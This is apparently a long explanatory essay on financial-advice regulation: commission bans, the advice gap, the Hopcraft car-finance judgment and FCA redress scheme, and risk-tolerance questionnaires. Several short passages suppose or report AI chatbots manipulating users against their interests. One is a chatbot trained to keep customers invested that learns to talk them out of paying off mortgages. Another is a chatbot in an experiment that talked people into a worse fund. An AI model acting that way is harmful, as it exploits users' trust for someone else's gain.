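Opponents of bans argue that commissions let people with modest savings get advice they would never pay for directly. They say that without commissions, advisers concentrate on the rich and everyone else goes without advice, a problem known as the "advice gap".

Firms told the FCA that taking on a new client costs about £1,000, mostly because it takes time to establish the client's circumstances. At the average initial charge of 2.4%, a client with £250,000 brings in £6,000, but a client with £25,000 brings in £600, which does not cover the cost. The adviser could charge the smaller client £1,000, but that is 4% of £25,000, and few people would agree to pay it.

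Firms became less interested in small clients. A 2016 government review found that the share of advisory firms requiring a portfolio of more than £100,000 rose from about 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. Around the time of the reforms, the share of retail investment products sold without advice also rose, from about 40% to about two-thirds, though some of those buyers may have been happy to choose for themselves.

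Going without advice can be expensive. By 2020, 54% of British adults with at least £10,000 to invest, about 8.4 million people, had received no professional help in the past year. Of everyone with more than that amount, 37% held it all in cash. In an FCA illustration, £10,000 left in cash from 2008 to 2018 grew to £11,720, while the same sum invested grew to £21,905. A further charge of 1% a year would have reduced the value of the investment to about £20,000. On those figures, a saver would have done far better investing through an adviser on commission than holding cash without an adviser.

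That comparison makes the industry look better than it should, because it covers a decade of unusually good returns and assumes the saver would otherwise have stayed in cash. Supporters of bans also point out that clients paid for commission-based advice through higher product charges, and that those who bought large investments subsidised those who bought small ones.

Commissions also don't seem to close the advice gap where they remain legal. Most EU countries allow them, yet more than 70% of EU citizens have never invested in financial products, according to Renew Europe's *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026). The FCA found that the Dutch, after their ban, were more confident than the British about investing for themselves and less likely to suffer from a lack of help. Of the British adults who might have needed advice but did not take it, 67% said they thought they didn't need it.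 They could be wrong, but a commission would give an adviser a reason to sell to them, not necessarily to help them.

I don't think these replies fully answer the objection, because the British ban very probably made advice harder to get for some people with small savings. But the replies are good reasons to doubt that restoring commissions would be the best way to help those people.

Britain has instead tried to make help cheaper. Under a regime called targeted support, which began in April 2026, authorised firms can suggest a product or action to a group of customers with similar circumstances. A pension company might identify customers who are withdrawing money fast enough to run out in their seventies, and suggest that they withdraw more slowly. An adviser would first ask about a spouse's pension, other savings and health, but a firm offering targeted support needs only enough information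 to place the customer in the right group, which avoids much of the £1,000 cost.

The cheaper service is less tailored, so a suggestion that suits most people in a group may be wrong for a particular customer, who has to realise that it was not made for them personally. Firms can also offer the service without a separate fee and recover the cost from their products, which gives them a reason to suggest those products.

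Software can also cut the cost of advice. The FCA put the average total charge for automated advice at 0.8% a year, less than half that for a human adviser. Only 1.3% of British adults had used it in the year before the 2020 survey, partly because people wanted to speak to a person and distrusted unfamiliar brands. Chatbots have since made many people more comfortable asking software about money, and automated advice that costs almost nothing to provide would considerably weaken the case for commissions.

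### Conflicts the bans leave standing

An adviser who charges a percentage of the client's investments earns more when those investments are larger. Suppose a client with £200,000 invested also has a £60,000 mortgage at 5% interest. Paying off the mortgage from the investments would save the client £3,000 a year without risk, but an adviser who charges 0.8% a year would lose £480 a year in fees. The adviser has similar reasons to discourage the client from buying an annuity, helping a child to buy a house or keeping money in a savings account.

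A percentage charge also rewards advisers for keeping clients on services they don't need. The FCA found that firms offering both one-off and continuing advice put more than 90% of new clients on continuing advice, although most consumers it interviewed wanted help only with particular decisions. In Australia, large financial firms charged clients, including some who had died, for continuing advice that the firms never gave. By the end of 2022, six of these firms had paid or offered A$4.7 billion in compensation for such charges and for bad advice.

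The worst problems in Britain came from fees that clients paid only if they followed the advice. The commission ban did not cover these fees because they came from the client, but they gave advisers the same incentive as a commission. In 2017, thousands of members of the British Steel pension scheme had to decide whether to give up a guaranteed income for a lump sum to invest. Many advisers earned a percentage of the sum if the member transferred and nothing if the member stayed. The FCA later judged 46% of the advice unsuitable, and in 2020 it banned most such fees for pension transfers.

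Firms can profit from recommending their own products without commissions. If a bank's adviser recommends the bank's fund, the bank earns the management fee. British advisers who consider only a limited range of products must call themselves "restricted", but a client could easily miss what that word implies.

Managers can also pressure staff through targets, bonuses and the threat of demotion. In 2013 the FCA fined Lloyds Banking Group £28 million for its sales incentives. One adviser had sold insurance to himself, his wife and a colleague to avoid demotion. The conduct predated the commission ban, but a ban on payments from outside companies would not have prevented it, because the bank set the targets for its own employees.

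### Bans in American medicine

American law has banned some of the same incentives in medicine for decades. The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully offer or accept anything of value in return for referring patients or business paid for by federal health programmes. The Stark law forbids doctors from referring Medicare patients for certain services, such as laboratory tests and scans, to a business in which they or their close relatives have a financial interest. The government does not have to prove a bad motive under the Stark law, so an honest doctor can break it by sending a Medicare patient to the best laboratory in town if the doctor owns a share of that laboratory. Patients cannot waive either ban by consenting. Both laws have many exceptions, and one in the Stark law lets many doctors profit from tests carried out within their own practice, much as a bank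 profits from selling its own funds.

### Finding the conflict

A commission ban protects even clients who have never heard of commissions, and regulators can enforce it without judging the advice. These are considerable advantages over disclosure for a client who could never evaluate a superhuman adviser's reasoning.

To enforce a ban, regulators have to recognise commissions that are presented as something else. Soon after the British ban, the advice firm Sesame arranged for product providers to buy services from it in return for a place on the list of products its advisers could recommend. The FCA concluded that the providers were paying for access to clients, and fined Sesame £1.6 million in 2014. Australia's wide definition covers any benefit that could reasonably be expected to influence advice. It catches more arrangements like this, but regulators also have to judge what might influence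 an adviser.

If a fund manager paid an AI developer to have its chatbot recommend a fund, investigators could trace the payment in the same way. They would have a harder time if the developer had trained the chatbot to keep customers invested and it had learned to talk them out of paying off their mortgages. No outside company would have paid for that advice, and the developer might not know the chatbot was giving it.

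## Hidden commissions on British car loans

Britain's commission ban covers advice on investments, but not the loans with which most people buy their cars. The dealer who sells the car usually arranges the loan as well, in a process that the UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another (Respondents) v Close Brothers Limited (Appellant)* (2025) describes:

1. The customer chooses a car and agrees a price.
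2. The dealer passes the customer's financial details to a panel of lenders and presents an offer from one of them.
3. The dealer sells the car to the lender, and the customer hires it from the lender in monthly instalments, usually with an option to buy it at the end.
4. The lender pays the dealer a commission for the introduction.

The customer has no contract with the dealer and generally does not speak to the lender. Dealers very often said nothing about the commission, or said only that there might be one.

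Some lenders also let the dealer set the interest rate and paid the dealer more for setting a higher one. Suppose a customer borrows £10,000 over four years from a lender that would accept 6%. If the dealer sets the rate at 9%, the customer pays about £670 more in interest. If the lender gives the dealer half of that, the dealer earns about £335 for making the loan more expensive. The customer sees only a monthly payment of £249 and doesn't know it could have been £235.

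### Three borrowers

Amy Hopcraft, a 22-year-old student nurse, borrowed £8,280 for a second-hand Fiat in 2014. The dealer offered her only one loan and gave her no advice, and the lender paid the dealer £183.26. Nobody told her about the payment, though she doubted that knowing would have changed her decision.

Andrew Wrench, a postman, borrowed £5,995 toward an Audi in 2015. The dealer had told him it would find him the best rate from its panel of lenders. The lender mentioned commission only in its standard terms.

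Marcus Johnson bought a car for £6,499, and the lender, FirstRand, paid the dealer about £1,650 in commission. The dealer had given him a "Suitability Document", which he signed without reading. As Watts (2025) recounts in *Hopcraft v Close Brothers Ltd*, the document listed 22 lenders, with FirstRand eleventh, and promised to identify the loan that best met his needs. It also said that the dealer "may receive a commission", but not that the dealer had to give FirstRand first refusal on all its credit sales.

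The three borrowers sued their lenders, arguing that the commissions were bribes or that the lenders had helped the dealers profit in breach of a fiduciary duty. All three won in the Court of Appeal in *Johnson v FirstRand Bank Ltd* (2024). The judges treated arranging the loan as a separate service from selling the car, and held that a dealer who provided it was a fiduciary. *Permission to appeal granted in landmark decision on car finance commission*, a summary by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, says a dealer could lawfully take a commission only after disclosing it sufficiently and obtaining the customer's informed consent.

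None of the dealers had obtained the customer's informed consent. According to Mondaq's *Court of Appeal hands down decision in motor finance test case*, the judges thought the commission on Wrench's loan was as secret as the one on Hopcraft's, even though it was mentioned "buried in the small print". Johnson's document disclosed enough that the payment wasn't secret, but too little for him to give informed consent.

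The decision alarmed lenders because few had worked to that standard. The FCA's rules required dealers to disclose a commission that could affect their impartiality or the customer's decision, but did not generally require anyone to reveal the amount or ask for consent.

### Why the dealers owed no loyalty

On 1 August 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the decision on bribery and fiduciary duty in all three cases. The judges reasoned that a commission is a bribe only if it tempts the recipient to betray a duty of loyalty, so they had to decide whether the dealers owed one.

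Trustees and company directors owe such a duty automatically, but anyone else must have undertaken it. According to the court's official summary, *Hopcraft and another (Res) v Close Brothers Limited (App)* (2025), a person becomes a fiduciary by consciously taking responsibility for another's property or affairs when that person knows, or ought to realise, that the other expects loyalty. No express promise of loyalty is needed, because courts judge the matter objectively from the contract and the surrounding facts.

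The judges thought such an undertaking is hard to infer in commerce, because businesses normally look after their own interests and a customer who knows that the other side profits from a sale can't readily assume that its help is selfless.

The customers' strongest argument was that they had relied on the dealers. The court answered that being able to influence a decision does not make someone a fiduciary. Ordinary trust is not enough either, since people trust many sellers to be competent and honest without expecting them to set aside their own interests. *Fiduciary Duties Under English Law* (2026), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes trust as a result of the undertaking, and therefore as evidence of it. *Supreme Court judgment on motor commission*, a summary by the law firm TLT, adds that a customer's vulnerability or lack of sophistication does not create the duty either.

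The judges compared the dealer to a waiter recommending wine. The waiter may know far more about wine than the diner, who may follow the recommendation without question, but the waiter still works for the restaurant. Superior knowledge, even combined with the customer's trust, is therefore not enough to create a duty to put the customer's interests first.

Under this test, the car dealers clearly owed their customers no duty of loyalty. They were trying to sell cars, and arranging credit was part of the sale. They gave no assurance that they would put their own interests aside, and they had no authority to sign anything for the customer. The Consumer Credit Act 1974 even treats a dealer in these negotiations as the lender's agent. The promise to find Wrench the best rate did not change the result, because the judges thought a dealer could promise the best deal without promising to be selfless.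 A dealer who broke that promise might be liable for breach of contract or misrepresentation, but not for taking a bribe.

### What counts as consent to a commission

Under English law, an adviser who is a fiduciary must disclose all the material facts about a commission and obtain the client's fully informed consent. How much detail the adviser must give depends on the circumstances.

Until the Supreme Court abolished the category in 2025, courts also recognised a "half-secret" commission, which the adviser had partly disclosed. Now, according to Gough Square Chambers' *Consumer credit column February 2026* (2026), a client has either properly authorised a fiduciary's commission or not. If not, whoever paid it is liable for the full amount. A fiduciary who wrote "we may receive a commission" and then took £1,650 would very probably fail this test, much as an American investment adviser would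 for using "may" about a payment already arranged.

The Supreme Court demanded more of advisers who need consent, but confirmed that dealers in ordinary car sales don't need it because they are not fiduciaries.

### Why Johnson still won

Johnson had a second claim, under section 140A of the Consumer Credit Act, which allows a court to reopen a loan if the relationship between lender and borrower is unfair. The borrower does not have to show that anyone was a fiduciary, and the court can consider almost anything relevant.

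They held that failing to disclose a commission does not always make a loan unfair. Three other facts mattered in Johnson's case:

- The commission was 25% of the amount he borrowed and 55% of what he paid for credit. Of roughly £3,000 in interest and fees, more than half went to the dealer.
- The dealer's document gave the false impression that it was choosing among many lenders for him, when FirstRand had first refusal.
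- Johnson had not read the document. This counted against him, but not heavily, because he was commercially unsophisticated and the document gave the relevant statements no prominence.

The Supreme Court ordered FirstRand to pay him the commission with interest. The Court of Appeal had relied on evidence that he had overpaid for the car, but the Supreme Court gave that evidence no weight because his lawyers had not pleaded the point and nobody had explored it at trial.

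Johnson's inexperience could not make the dealer a fiduciary, but it helped excuse Johnson for not reading the paperwork. A disadvantage of section 140A is that its results are hard to predict. Hopcraft's trial judge had rejected her claim under the same section because the commission on her loan, about 7% of her interest charges, was "very low", and she did not appeal on that point.

### The compensation scheme

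Millions of borrowers might have had a claim like Johnson's, so on 30 March 2026 the FCA set up a scheme to settle them without separate lawsuits. It covers loans made between 6 April 2007 and 1 November 2024. Under the FCA's *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (2026), a borrower qualifies if nobody clearly disclosed at least one of three things:

- The dealer could set the interest rate to earn more commission.
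- The commission was at least 39% of the cost of credit and at least 10% of the loan.
- The dealer used only one lender, or gave one lender first refusal. Lenders can escape this one if the customer could see the connection, for instance because the lender shared the car manufacturer's name.

The scheme treats commissions as too small to matter if they were up to £120 on loans before April 2014, or up to £150 on later ones. It also excludes borrowers who paid no interest, and lenders can avoid paying if they prove that no better deal was available.

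Borrowers in Johnson's position get the whole commission back. Most others get the average of the commission and their estimated loss from the secrecy. For loans since April 2014, the FCA estimates this loss by assuming that the interest rate would otherwise have been 17% lower. If a borrower paid £2,000 in interest and the dealer received £600 in commission, the estimated loss is about £340 and the payment is about £470, plus interest for the delay. A cap reduces the payment in about a third of cases.

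The FCA narrowed the scheme after consulting on it, and the FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026) compares the two versions:

| | Proposal, October 2025 | Final scheme, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible loans | 14.2 million | 12.1 million |
| Expected share of borrowers claiming | 85% | 75% |
| Compensation | £8.2 billion | £7.5 billion |
| Total cost to firms | £11 billion | £9.1 billion |

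The average payment would be about £830 per loan. The FCA estimates that settling the claims through the courts and the Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves customers' complaints against firms, would cost lenders over £6 billion more.

The scheme has not yet paid anyone. The finance arms of Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz, the lender CA Auto Finance, and the consumer group Consumer Voice have challenged it. The disputed points include how to identify claims made too late and when a visible link between lender and manufacturer excuses a tie. Lenders also say the FCA "worked backwards" to justify compensation (Norman, 2026, *FCA 'worked backwards' to justify car finance redress, say lenders*).

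On 2 July the Upper Tribunal, the court hearing the challenge, suspended the duty to calculate and pay compensation. It has set the hearing for 16 February to 3 March 2027. The FCA expects payments to begin in 2027 if it wins and nobody appeals (*Motor finance scheme partially suspended*). If it loses and has to design a new scheme, payments could be delayed until 2028 or later.

On 26 November the FCA admitted that it had put some loans in the wrong category when calculating the 17% figure (Wraight, 2026, *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors*). It expects the correction to change the figure by less than one percentage point in either direction, worth under £10 per loan on average. It also asked Barclays to pause its offers of full and final settlements to customers.

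The error is small, but it affects the most debatable part of the scheme. A clerk can check the lender's records to see whether a dealer controlled the interest rate or had a tie to one lender, but the FCA has to use other loans to estimate what the borrower would have paid if the dealer had disclosed this.

### Whether loyalty should require an undertaking

The main argument for requiring an undertaking is that fiduciary duty is severe. A fiduciary may have to hand over a profit even if the client lost nothing. If knowing more than a trusting customer were enough to create that duty, plumbers and shop assistants would owe it, and they could not tell in advance which customers trusted them too much. Customers without a fiduciary still have contract law, the law of misrepresentation and statutes such as the one that helped Johnson.

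Watts, a legal scholar, tentatively agrees with the results of the three cases but not with the reasoning. He thinks Johnson's dealer did give an undertaking, because an ordinary reader of the Suitability Document would have believed that someone was exercising serious judgement on the customer's behalf. A waiter doesn't claim to do that. A restaurant also sells both the food and the wine, whereas the dealer was recommending other companies' loans.

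Watts also objects to treating loyalty as all or nothing. Estate agents owe duties to several sellers at once, and some trustees are also beneficiaries of the trusts they run. A dealer could have an obvious interest in selling the car and still owe loyalty in choosing the loan. Watts would let such a dealer keep a reasonable fee from the lender without disclosing the exact amount. That would answer much of the worry about severity, since modest commissions like Hopcraft's would be safe. Courts would still have to decide what was reasonable.

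The undertaking test has more worrying results when the client cannot check the advice at all. For example, a borrower might describe her finances to a chatbot with more expertise in credit than any human broker. The chatbot recommends a loan and the lender pays the developer, but the terms of service describe the chatbot's answers as general information.

Under the Supreme Court's test, neither the chatbot's expertise nor the borrower's trust would make the developer a fiduciary, and the terms of service would count against the borrower. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the judges put search engines in the same group as waiters. Hopcraft could at least have asked a bank for a rival quote and compared the interest rates. A borrower who asks whether to take out a loan at all, given how her income is likely to change over the next ten years, can't check the answer that way. She is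 therefore more dependent on the advice, but the test gives that no extra weight.

She might still do better than the car buyers, because a chatbot, unlike a dealer, may not seem to be selling anything. If it offered to find the best loan for her, a reasonable onlooker could more easily take that as a promise to act for her alone. Some scholars argue that AI developers implicitly make this promise.

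The developer could weaken her case by displaying a prominent notice that lenders sometimes pay the developer. That notice would be far too vague to obtain a client's informed consent if the developer were a fiduciary, but it could help prevent the developer from becoming one by making its financial interest apparent. American brokers cannot escape their best-interest duty this way, because Regulation Best Interest imposes the duty when they make a recommendation, whether or not they have promised to be loyal.

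## Questionnaires that measure a client's tolerance for risk

Regulation Best Interest applies whenever a broker recommends a security to an ordinary client, and whether the broker complied depends partly on the client. A fund that holds only shares may be sensible for a 30-year-old with a secure job but far too risky for an 80-year-old who needs the money next spring. Regulators therefore compare the recommendation with the client's profile.

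American and European rules require much the same client profile. FINRA's suitability rule requires American brokers to try to learn facts such as the client's age, tax status and tolerance for risk. European law covers the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including the ability to bear losses) and objectives (including tolerance for risk). Britain's rules follow the European pattern. *Assessing suitability* (2011), a review by the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, explains that advisers must also establish, where relevant, how long the client wants to hold the investment and what it is for.

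Payslips, tax returns and other documents can confirm most of these facts, but they don't show how large a loss a client could tolerate. Advisers have to ask, and many use a questionnaire that turns the answers into a score.

### From answers to a portfolio

The questionnaire below is invented, but many real ones work similarly. The retiree with $200,000 answers five questions. Each answer scores from 1 to 5 points, with higher scores for answers that suggest a greater tolerance for risk.

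| Question | Retiree's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| When will you need the money? | In 5 to 10 years | 3 |
| How much of your savings is this? | About half | 3 |
| What have you invested in before? | Funds, but no individual shares | 3 |
| How do you feel about losses? | I would accept small ones for a better return | 3 |
| What would you do after a large fall? | Depends on the wording | 2 or 4 |

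The total score determines the percentage of the money that goes into shares: 20% for a score of 5 to 9, 40% for 10 to 14, 60% for 15 to 19, and 80% for 20 or more. The rest goes into bonds. The retiree's first four answers add up to 12 points, so the fifth will determine the allocation.

Suppose the firm words the question like this: "Your $200,000 has fallen to $160,000 in a year. What do you do?" The retiree imagines losing $40,000 and chooses "sell some of it", which earns 2 points. The total score is 14, so the retiree is given a portfolio with 40% in shares.

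Now suppose the firm writes, "Markets sometimes fall by 20% before recovering. What would you do?" The same retiree chooses "wait", which earns 4 points. That brings the total to 16, which puts the retiree in a portfolio with 60% in shares.

Both questions describe a 20% loss, but the retiree's answer to the second leads to another $40,000 being invested in shares. If shares fell by 40% and bonds held their value, the retiree would lose $48,000 instead of $32,000. The retiree answers both questions sincerely, and an examiner who read the file would have no reason to suspect that a different wording would have changed the result.

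The Financial Services Authority reviewed 11 risk-profiling tools and found that nine could easily give a wrong result in some circumstances. In some cases, changing the answer to any one question could move a client into a riskier category. One firm scored the answer "neither yes or no" as a middling appetite for risk, so a client who understood none of the questions could end up in the middle of the scale. Another firm had one category with no shares and put more than half of the money in shares in the next category up. Some firms gave their riskier categories flattering names, such as "realistic" or "motivated".

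### How the adviser is judged

The client profile is meant to hold the adviser to account, but the adviser largely creates it:

1. The adviser or the firm writes or buys the questionnaire, and so decides what to ask and how to score it.
2. The adviser interprets the answers and records a profile.
3. The adviser recommends an investment that fits the profile.
4. An examiner checks whether the recommendation fits the profile.

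An examiner will catch an adviser who puts 80% of a retiree's money in shares when the retiree's risk profile supports 40%. But if a different wording of the questionnaire gives the same retiree a profile that supports 60%, a portfolio with 60% in shares passes. The examiner is comparing the advice with the adviser's description of the client, so the check can't establish that the advice fits the client, which the rules are supposed to ensure.

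An adviser may also gain from the riskier description. If share funds pay a 1% commission and bond funds pay nothing, the adviser earns $1,200 a year from the retiree under the second wording, compared with $800 under the first. Software does not remove this problem. Feng, Li and Liu (2025), in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, warn that firms may design the questions they ask new clients so as to sell them more than they need. But a firm could choose the second wording innocently, because it is shorter or clients find it less upsetting.

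The circularity is only partial, because examiners can check a client's age and wealth independently, interview the client, look for patterns across clients, or criticise the questionnaire itself, as the British regulator did. FINRA's *Reg BI and Form CRS*, a summary of problems its examiners have found at brokerage firms, treats a broker's use of the same written justification for different types of customer as a warning sign. FINRA also criticises firms that fail to keep profile records, because they struggle to show that they met their duty of care. A broker with a tidy but mistaken profile is still in a better position with examiners than one who understood the client well and wrote nothing down.

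### Whether the scores measure anything stable

The circularity would matter less if all competent questionnaires gave roughly the same result. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, tested this with 358 measures of people's appetite for risk, drawn from long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents in total. Some were based on how willing people said they were to take risks, some on how often they did risky things such as smoking, and some on their choices between gambles.

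The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Measures based on people's reports of their own willingness to take risks correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.41, but their correlation with the gambling tasks was only about 0.1 or less.

These figures probably make financial questionnaires look worse than they are, because many of the measures concerned driving, drinking or health, and a cautious investor may well be a reckless driver. Most of the self-reports also had only one question, and measures with several questions were considerably more reliable. But random error explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. A longer questionnaire would therefore give more consistent scores, though they might still differ from those of another firm's questionnaire.

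Bagaïni and colleagues also estimated how much of the difference between people's scores was real rather than random error. The real share was 61% for questions about willingness to take risks and only 25% for gambling tasks. People's answers drifted over the years and were most stable in middle age. The study did not look separately at periods after market crashes, when a client who has overestimated their own tolerance is most likely to sell at a loss. There is some evidence that self-reports predict what people go on to do, but few studies have tested this.

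Automated advisers have not settled on a standard questionnaire either. Ross (2019), in *To Advise, or Not to Advise*, summarises a study by Tertilt and Scholz of 13 robo-advisers in Germany, Britain and the United States. Most of the questionnaires failed a common statistical test of whether their questions measure the same thing. That is not necessarily a fault, since answers about a client's wealth need not correlate with answers about their comfort with risk. Some robo-advisers also asked questions and then ignored the answers when assessing risk. This is harder to excuse, because a client who answered carefully would have believed that the advice was more personal than it was.

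### The client's traits and the adviser's habits

If profiles worked as intended, clients with similar profiles would hold similar portfolios whichever adviser they used. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, tested this with the records of four Canadian financial institutions, which covered more than 10,000 advisers and their 800,000 clients. They measured how much of the variation in the proportion of clients' money held in shares could be explained by different facts:

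| What the researchers knew | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| The client's traits, including risk tolerance, age, time horizon, income and financial knowledge | 12% |
| Which adviser the client had | 22% |
| Both | 30% |

The advisers took some account of their clients' tolerance for risk. Clients with the lowest recorded tolerance held 40% in shares on average, and those with the highest held 80%. But if advisers were ranked by how much their clients held in shares, moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th would add 20 percentage points to a client's allocation, as much as the reworded question added for the retiree.

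To test whether clients simply choose advisers who share their tastes, Foerster and colleagues followed clients who had to change advisers because the old one died, retired or resigned. Their portfolios moved away from what the old adviser's clients typically held and toward what the new adviser's clients held, which suggests that the advisers shaped the portfolios. In an earlier draft, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) found that the best predictor of a client's share of risky investments was the adviser's own share.

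The 12% figure probably understates how much clients' real preferences matter, because the researchers had to use recorded risk tolerance, a noisy measure. But noise does not explain why clients' portfolios changed when their adviser changed. Clients paid 2.5% a year in total, 1.5 percentage points more than they would have paid for a life-cycle fund, which adjusts its mix of shares and bonds as the investor ages.

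American advisers also disagree about identical clients. Aubry and Yin (2025), in *What Stock Allocation Do Advisors Suggest and Does It Impact Clients?*, asked 400 of them to advise a hypothetical retired couple, both aged 65, with moderate tolerance for risk. On average, the advisers recommended putting 48% in shares, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. If the answers followed a bell curve, about a third of the advisers would have recommended less than 30% or more than 66%.

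Advisers who earned more of their income from fees based on the size of the client's portfolio recommended more shares. Working for a registered investment adviser, and therefore owing a fiduciary duty, made no detectable difference to what they recommended. An examiner would have trouble objecting to any but the most extreme recommendations, because "moderate" can describe a wide range of portfolios.

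Advisers can also change the risk tolerance they are supposed to record. In a companion survey of investors, Aubry and Yin found that 20% of those who had worked with an adviser thought the experience had increased their appetite for risk, and 13% thought it had reduced it. This isn't necessarily bad. Investors with average tolerance wanted only 39% in shares, while the advisers' average of 48% matched a standard benchmark for moderate investors, and advisers seemed to have a more realistic view of what shares earn. A client who learns that markets usually recover has a good reason to accept more risk, but the client's risk profile would look the same if the adviser had merely talked them into it.

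### The case for keeping a crude record

Even a flawed risk profile can help a regulator identify bad advice. The Financial Services Authority reviewed 366 client files that had failed its suitability requirements between 2008 and 2010, and found that 199 had failed because the investment did not match the client's attitude to risk. The files were not a representative sample, because the regulator sometimes concentrated on riskier firms. But without a record of each client's attitude, the advisers could have claimed afterward that the client had wanted the risk.

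A firm can also test a questionnaire in ways that it can't test an adviser's intuition. It can give the questionnaire to the same people twice, try different wordings, and compare the scores with what clients do when prices fall. The British regulator praised one firm for tracking how often advisers overrode the tool's result, and a supplier whose tool flagged contradictory answers for the adviser to discuss with the client. However, in Financial Planning Today's *Rory Percival warns*, Percival, a former FCA specialist, calls the improvement since 2011 disappointing.

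Experimental evidence also suggests that advice based on measured preferences can help. In *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026) measured the risk preferences of people in Britain. Those who agreed to continue received £50 to invest over ten weeks in a simulated market. Some invested alone, some received recommendations from software tuned to their preferences, and some had the software invest for them unless they overruled it.

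Having the software invest by default was worth almost £7.50 more to participants than investing alone. By the final week, about 38% of those investing alone had moved everything into cash, compared with 25% of those who received recommendations and 0.4% of those whose software invested by default.

The researchers calculated the £7.50 from the same measured preferences that the software used, so, as they acknowledge, anyone who followed the software made the best choice by construction. If the measurement was wrong, both the advice and the estimate of its value were wrong too. The client profile has the same circularity. People with the software also put less money into assets that were inferior to others on offer. This is a better sign that the software helped, because avoiding such assets is a good idea whatever one's tolerance for risk.

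### Possible repairs

One remedy is to have somebody other than the adviser measure the client's tolerance. Many firms already buy questionnaires from outside suppliers, but this provides little independence if the firm can choose one that produces convenient scores. The Financial Services Authority also found that many firms did not understand the tools they used. A more effective remedy would be for clients to take a standard test before choosing an adviser and bring the result with them. The adviser could still disagree with the result, but would have to explain why.

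Another approach is to rely on what clients have done. If the retiree sold everything when markets fell in March 2020, that is probably more informative than a guess about a hypothetical fall. But many clients have never invested through a crash, and others held on only because an adviser persuaded them to. The Canadian evidence suggests that past portfolios may reflect the previous adviser more than the client. Artificial gambling tasks avoid that problem, but they were the least reliable measures in the study by Bagaïni and colleagues.

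The most practical fix is to separate attitude to risk from capacity for loss, which is how much a client can lose without serious harm to their standard of living. The Financial Services Authority criticised tools that combined the two in one score, as the invented questionnaire does. A client who needs all of their savings within a year would score only 1 point on each of the first two questions, but could score 15 on the other three by answering boldly. The total of 17 would put 60% of that client's money in shares.

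Capacity can be worked out separately. Suppose the retiree needs $150,000 of the $200,000 for essential spending and so can afford to lose $50,000. If the adviser plans for shares to fall by 40% while bonds hold their value, the largest proportion *s* that can go into shares is given by

0.4 × *s* × $200,000 = $50,000

so *s* is 62.5%. A portfolio with 80% in shares is therefore too risky, however brave the retiree's answers. Another adviser or a regulator can check the calculation against the retiree's bills, although planning for a 40% fall is a matter of judgement. The limit does not settle whether the retiree should have 40% or 60% in shares, since both are affordable. That still depends on the retiree's attitude, and so on the wording of the fifth question.

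### Language models as profilers

Researchers have begun to compare language models with human advisers at assessing clients' risk profiles. *LLM's in Risk Profiling* (University of Zurich, 2025) summarises a study in which Thorsten Hens and Trine Nordlie gave descriptions of ten clients to bankers at a Swiss bank and to two early chatbots, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard. The bankers and chatbots rated each client's risk profile from 1 to 5, and each chatbot rated every client 16 times. In about half of the cases, the bankers' and chatbots' ratings did not differ significantly, and the differences elsewhere had little economic effect. The bankers' ratings varied more than the chatbots' did, while the chatbots tended to apply general rules and miss details that made a client unusual.

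Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, had 190 private-bank advisers choose one of seven portfolios, numbered from safest to riskiest, for each of ten fictional clients. The advisers' average choice was 3.68. Given only the client information, ChatGPT averaged 0.19 lower and Gemini 1.15 lower. Under the researchers' assumptions, choosing a portfolio one step safer lowers the client's expected return by about one percentage point a year.

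The researchers also added a human adviser's personal details and investments to the prompt. Gemini's recommendations then leaned toward that adviser's own portfolio, especially among the riskiest choices, while ChatGPT's did not. Human advisers with riskier portfolios were likewise more likely to recommend very risky ones. A firm could therefore reproduce the Canadian pattern in software by giving the model this information about the adviser who uses it.

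Both studies used human advisers as the standard, although advisers disagree widely about the same client. If a model recommends fewer shares than bankers do, its advice may be too cautious or theirs may be too risky. Both studies also gave the models finished descriptions of clients, so neither tested whether a chatbot can interview a real person well.

Software could interview the retiree, asking about the same loss in ten different ways and pointing out any contradictions. An examiner could also rerun the software with different wording to see whether the recommendation changed, which is impossible with a human adviser's conversation. But a chatbot in Greubel and colleagues' experiment talked people into a worse fund, and one could presumably also talk a client into a higher tolerance for risk. One safeguard would be to record the client's tolerance before the chatbot gives any advice,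 and to require the developer to justify any later increase.

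## Orders the client places without a recommendation

A client profile protects the client only when someone makes a recommendation. If a retiree phones a broker and asks to put $50,000 into one mining company, the broker can place the order without looking at the profile or asking whether the retiree can afford to lose the money. When the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest, it confirmed that the rule does not cover trades customers choose for themselves, even if the same broker advises them on other trades. Some duties still apply without a recommendation. For example, the MSRB, which writes the rules for dealing in municipal bonds, expects a dealer selling its own bonds to charge a fair price even if it did not recommend them.

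A broker who wants to sell the mining shares is therefore better off if the retiree seems to have thought of them alone.

### What counts as a recommendation

The SEC and FINRA have no fixed definition of a recommendation and judge each case on its circumstances. They look especially at whether a reasonable person would see a message as a "call to action" to trade a particular security or group of securities. The more closely the broker tailors the message to one customer or a targeted group, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation.

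FINRA's predecessor applied these tests to websites in NASD's *Notice to Members 01-23* (2001), which the SEC still cites:

| Usually not a recommendation | Likely to be a recommendation |
|---|---|
| A search tool that ranks a wide range of shares by criteria the customer picks | A tool that takes the customer's age, finances and goals, then lists particular securities to buy |
| An alert the customer asked for when a share reaches a certain price | A pop-up encouraging selected customers to buy a share |
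| A suggested mix of 60% shares, 20% bonds and 20% cash | The same mix, followed by a list of securities that would achieve it |
| A research report the customer requested | The same report with a note urging the customer to act on it |

A disclaimer does not release a broker from the duty if the message would reasonably look like a recommendation. NASD also told brokers to review unrequested messages the same way whether an employee or a computer program decided to send them.

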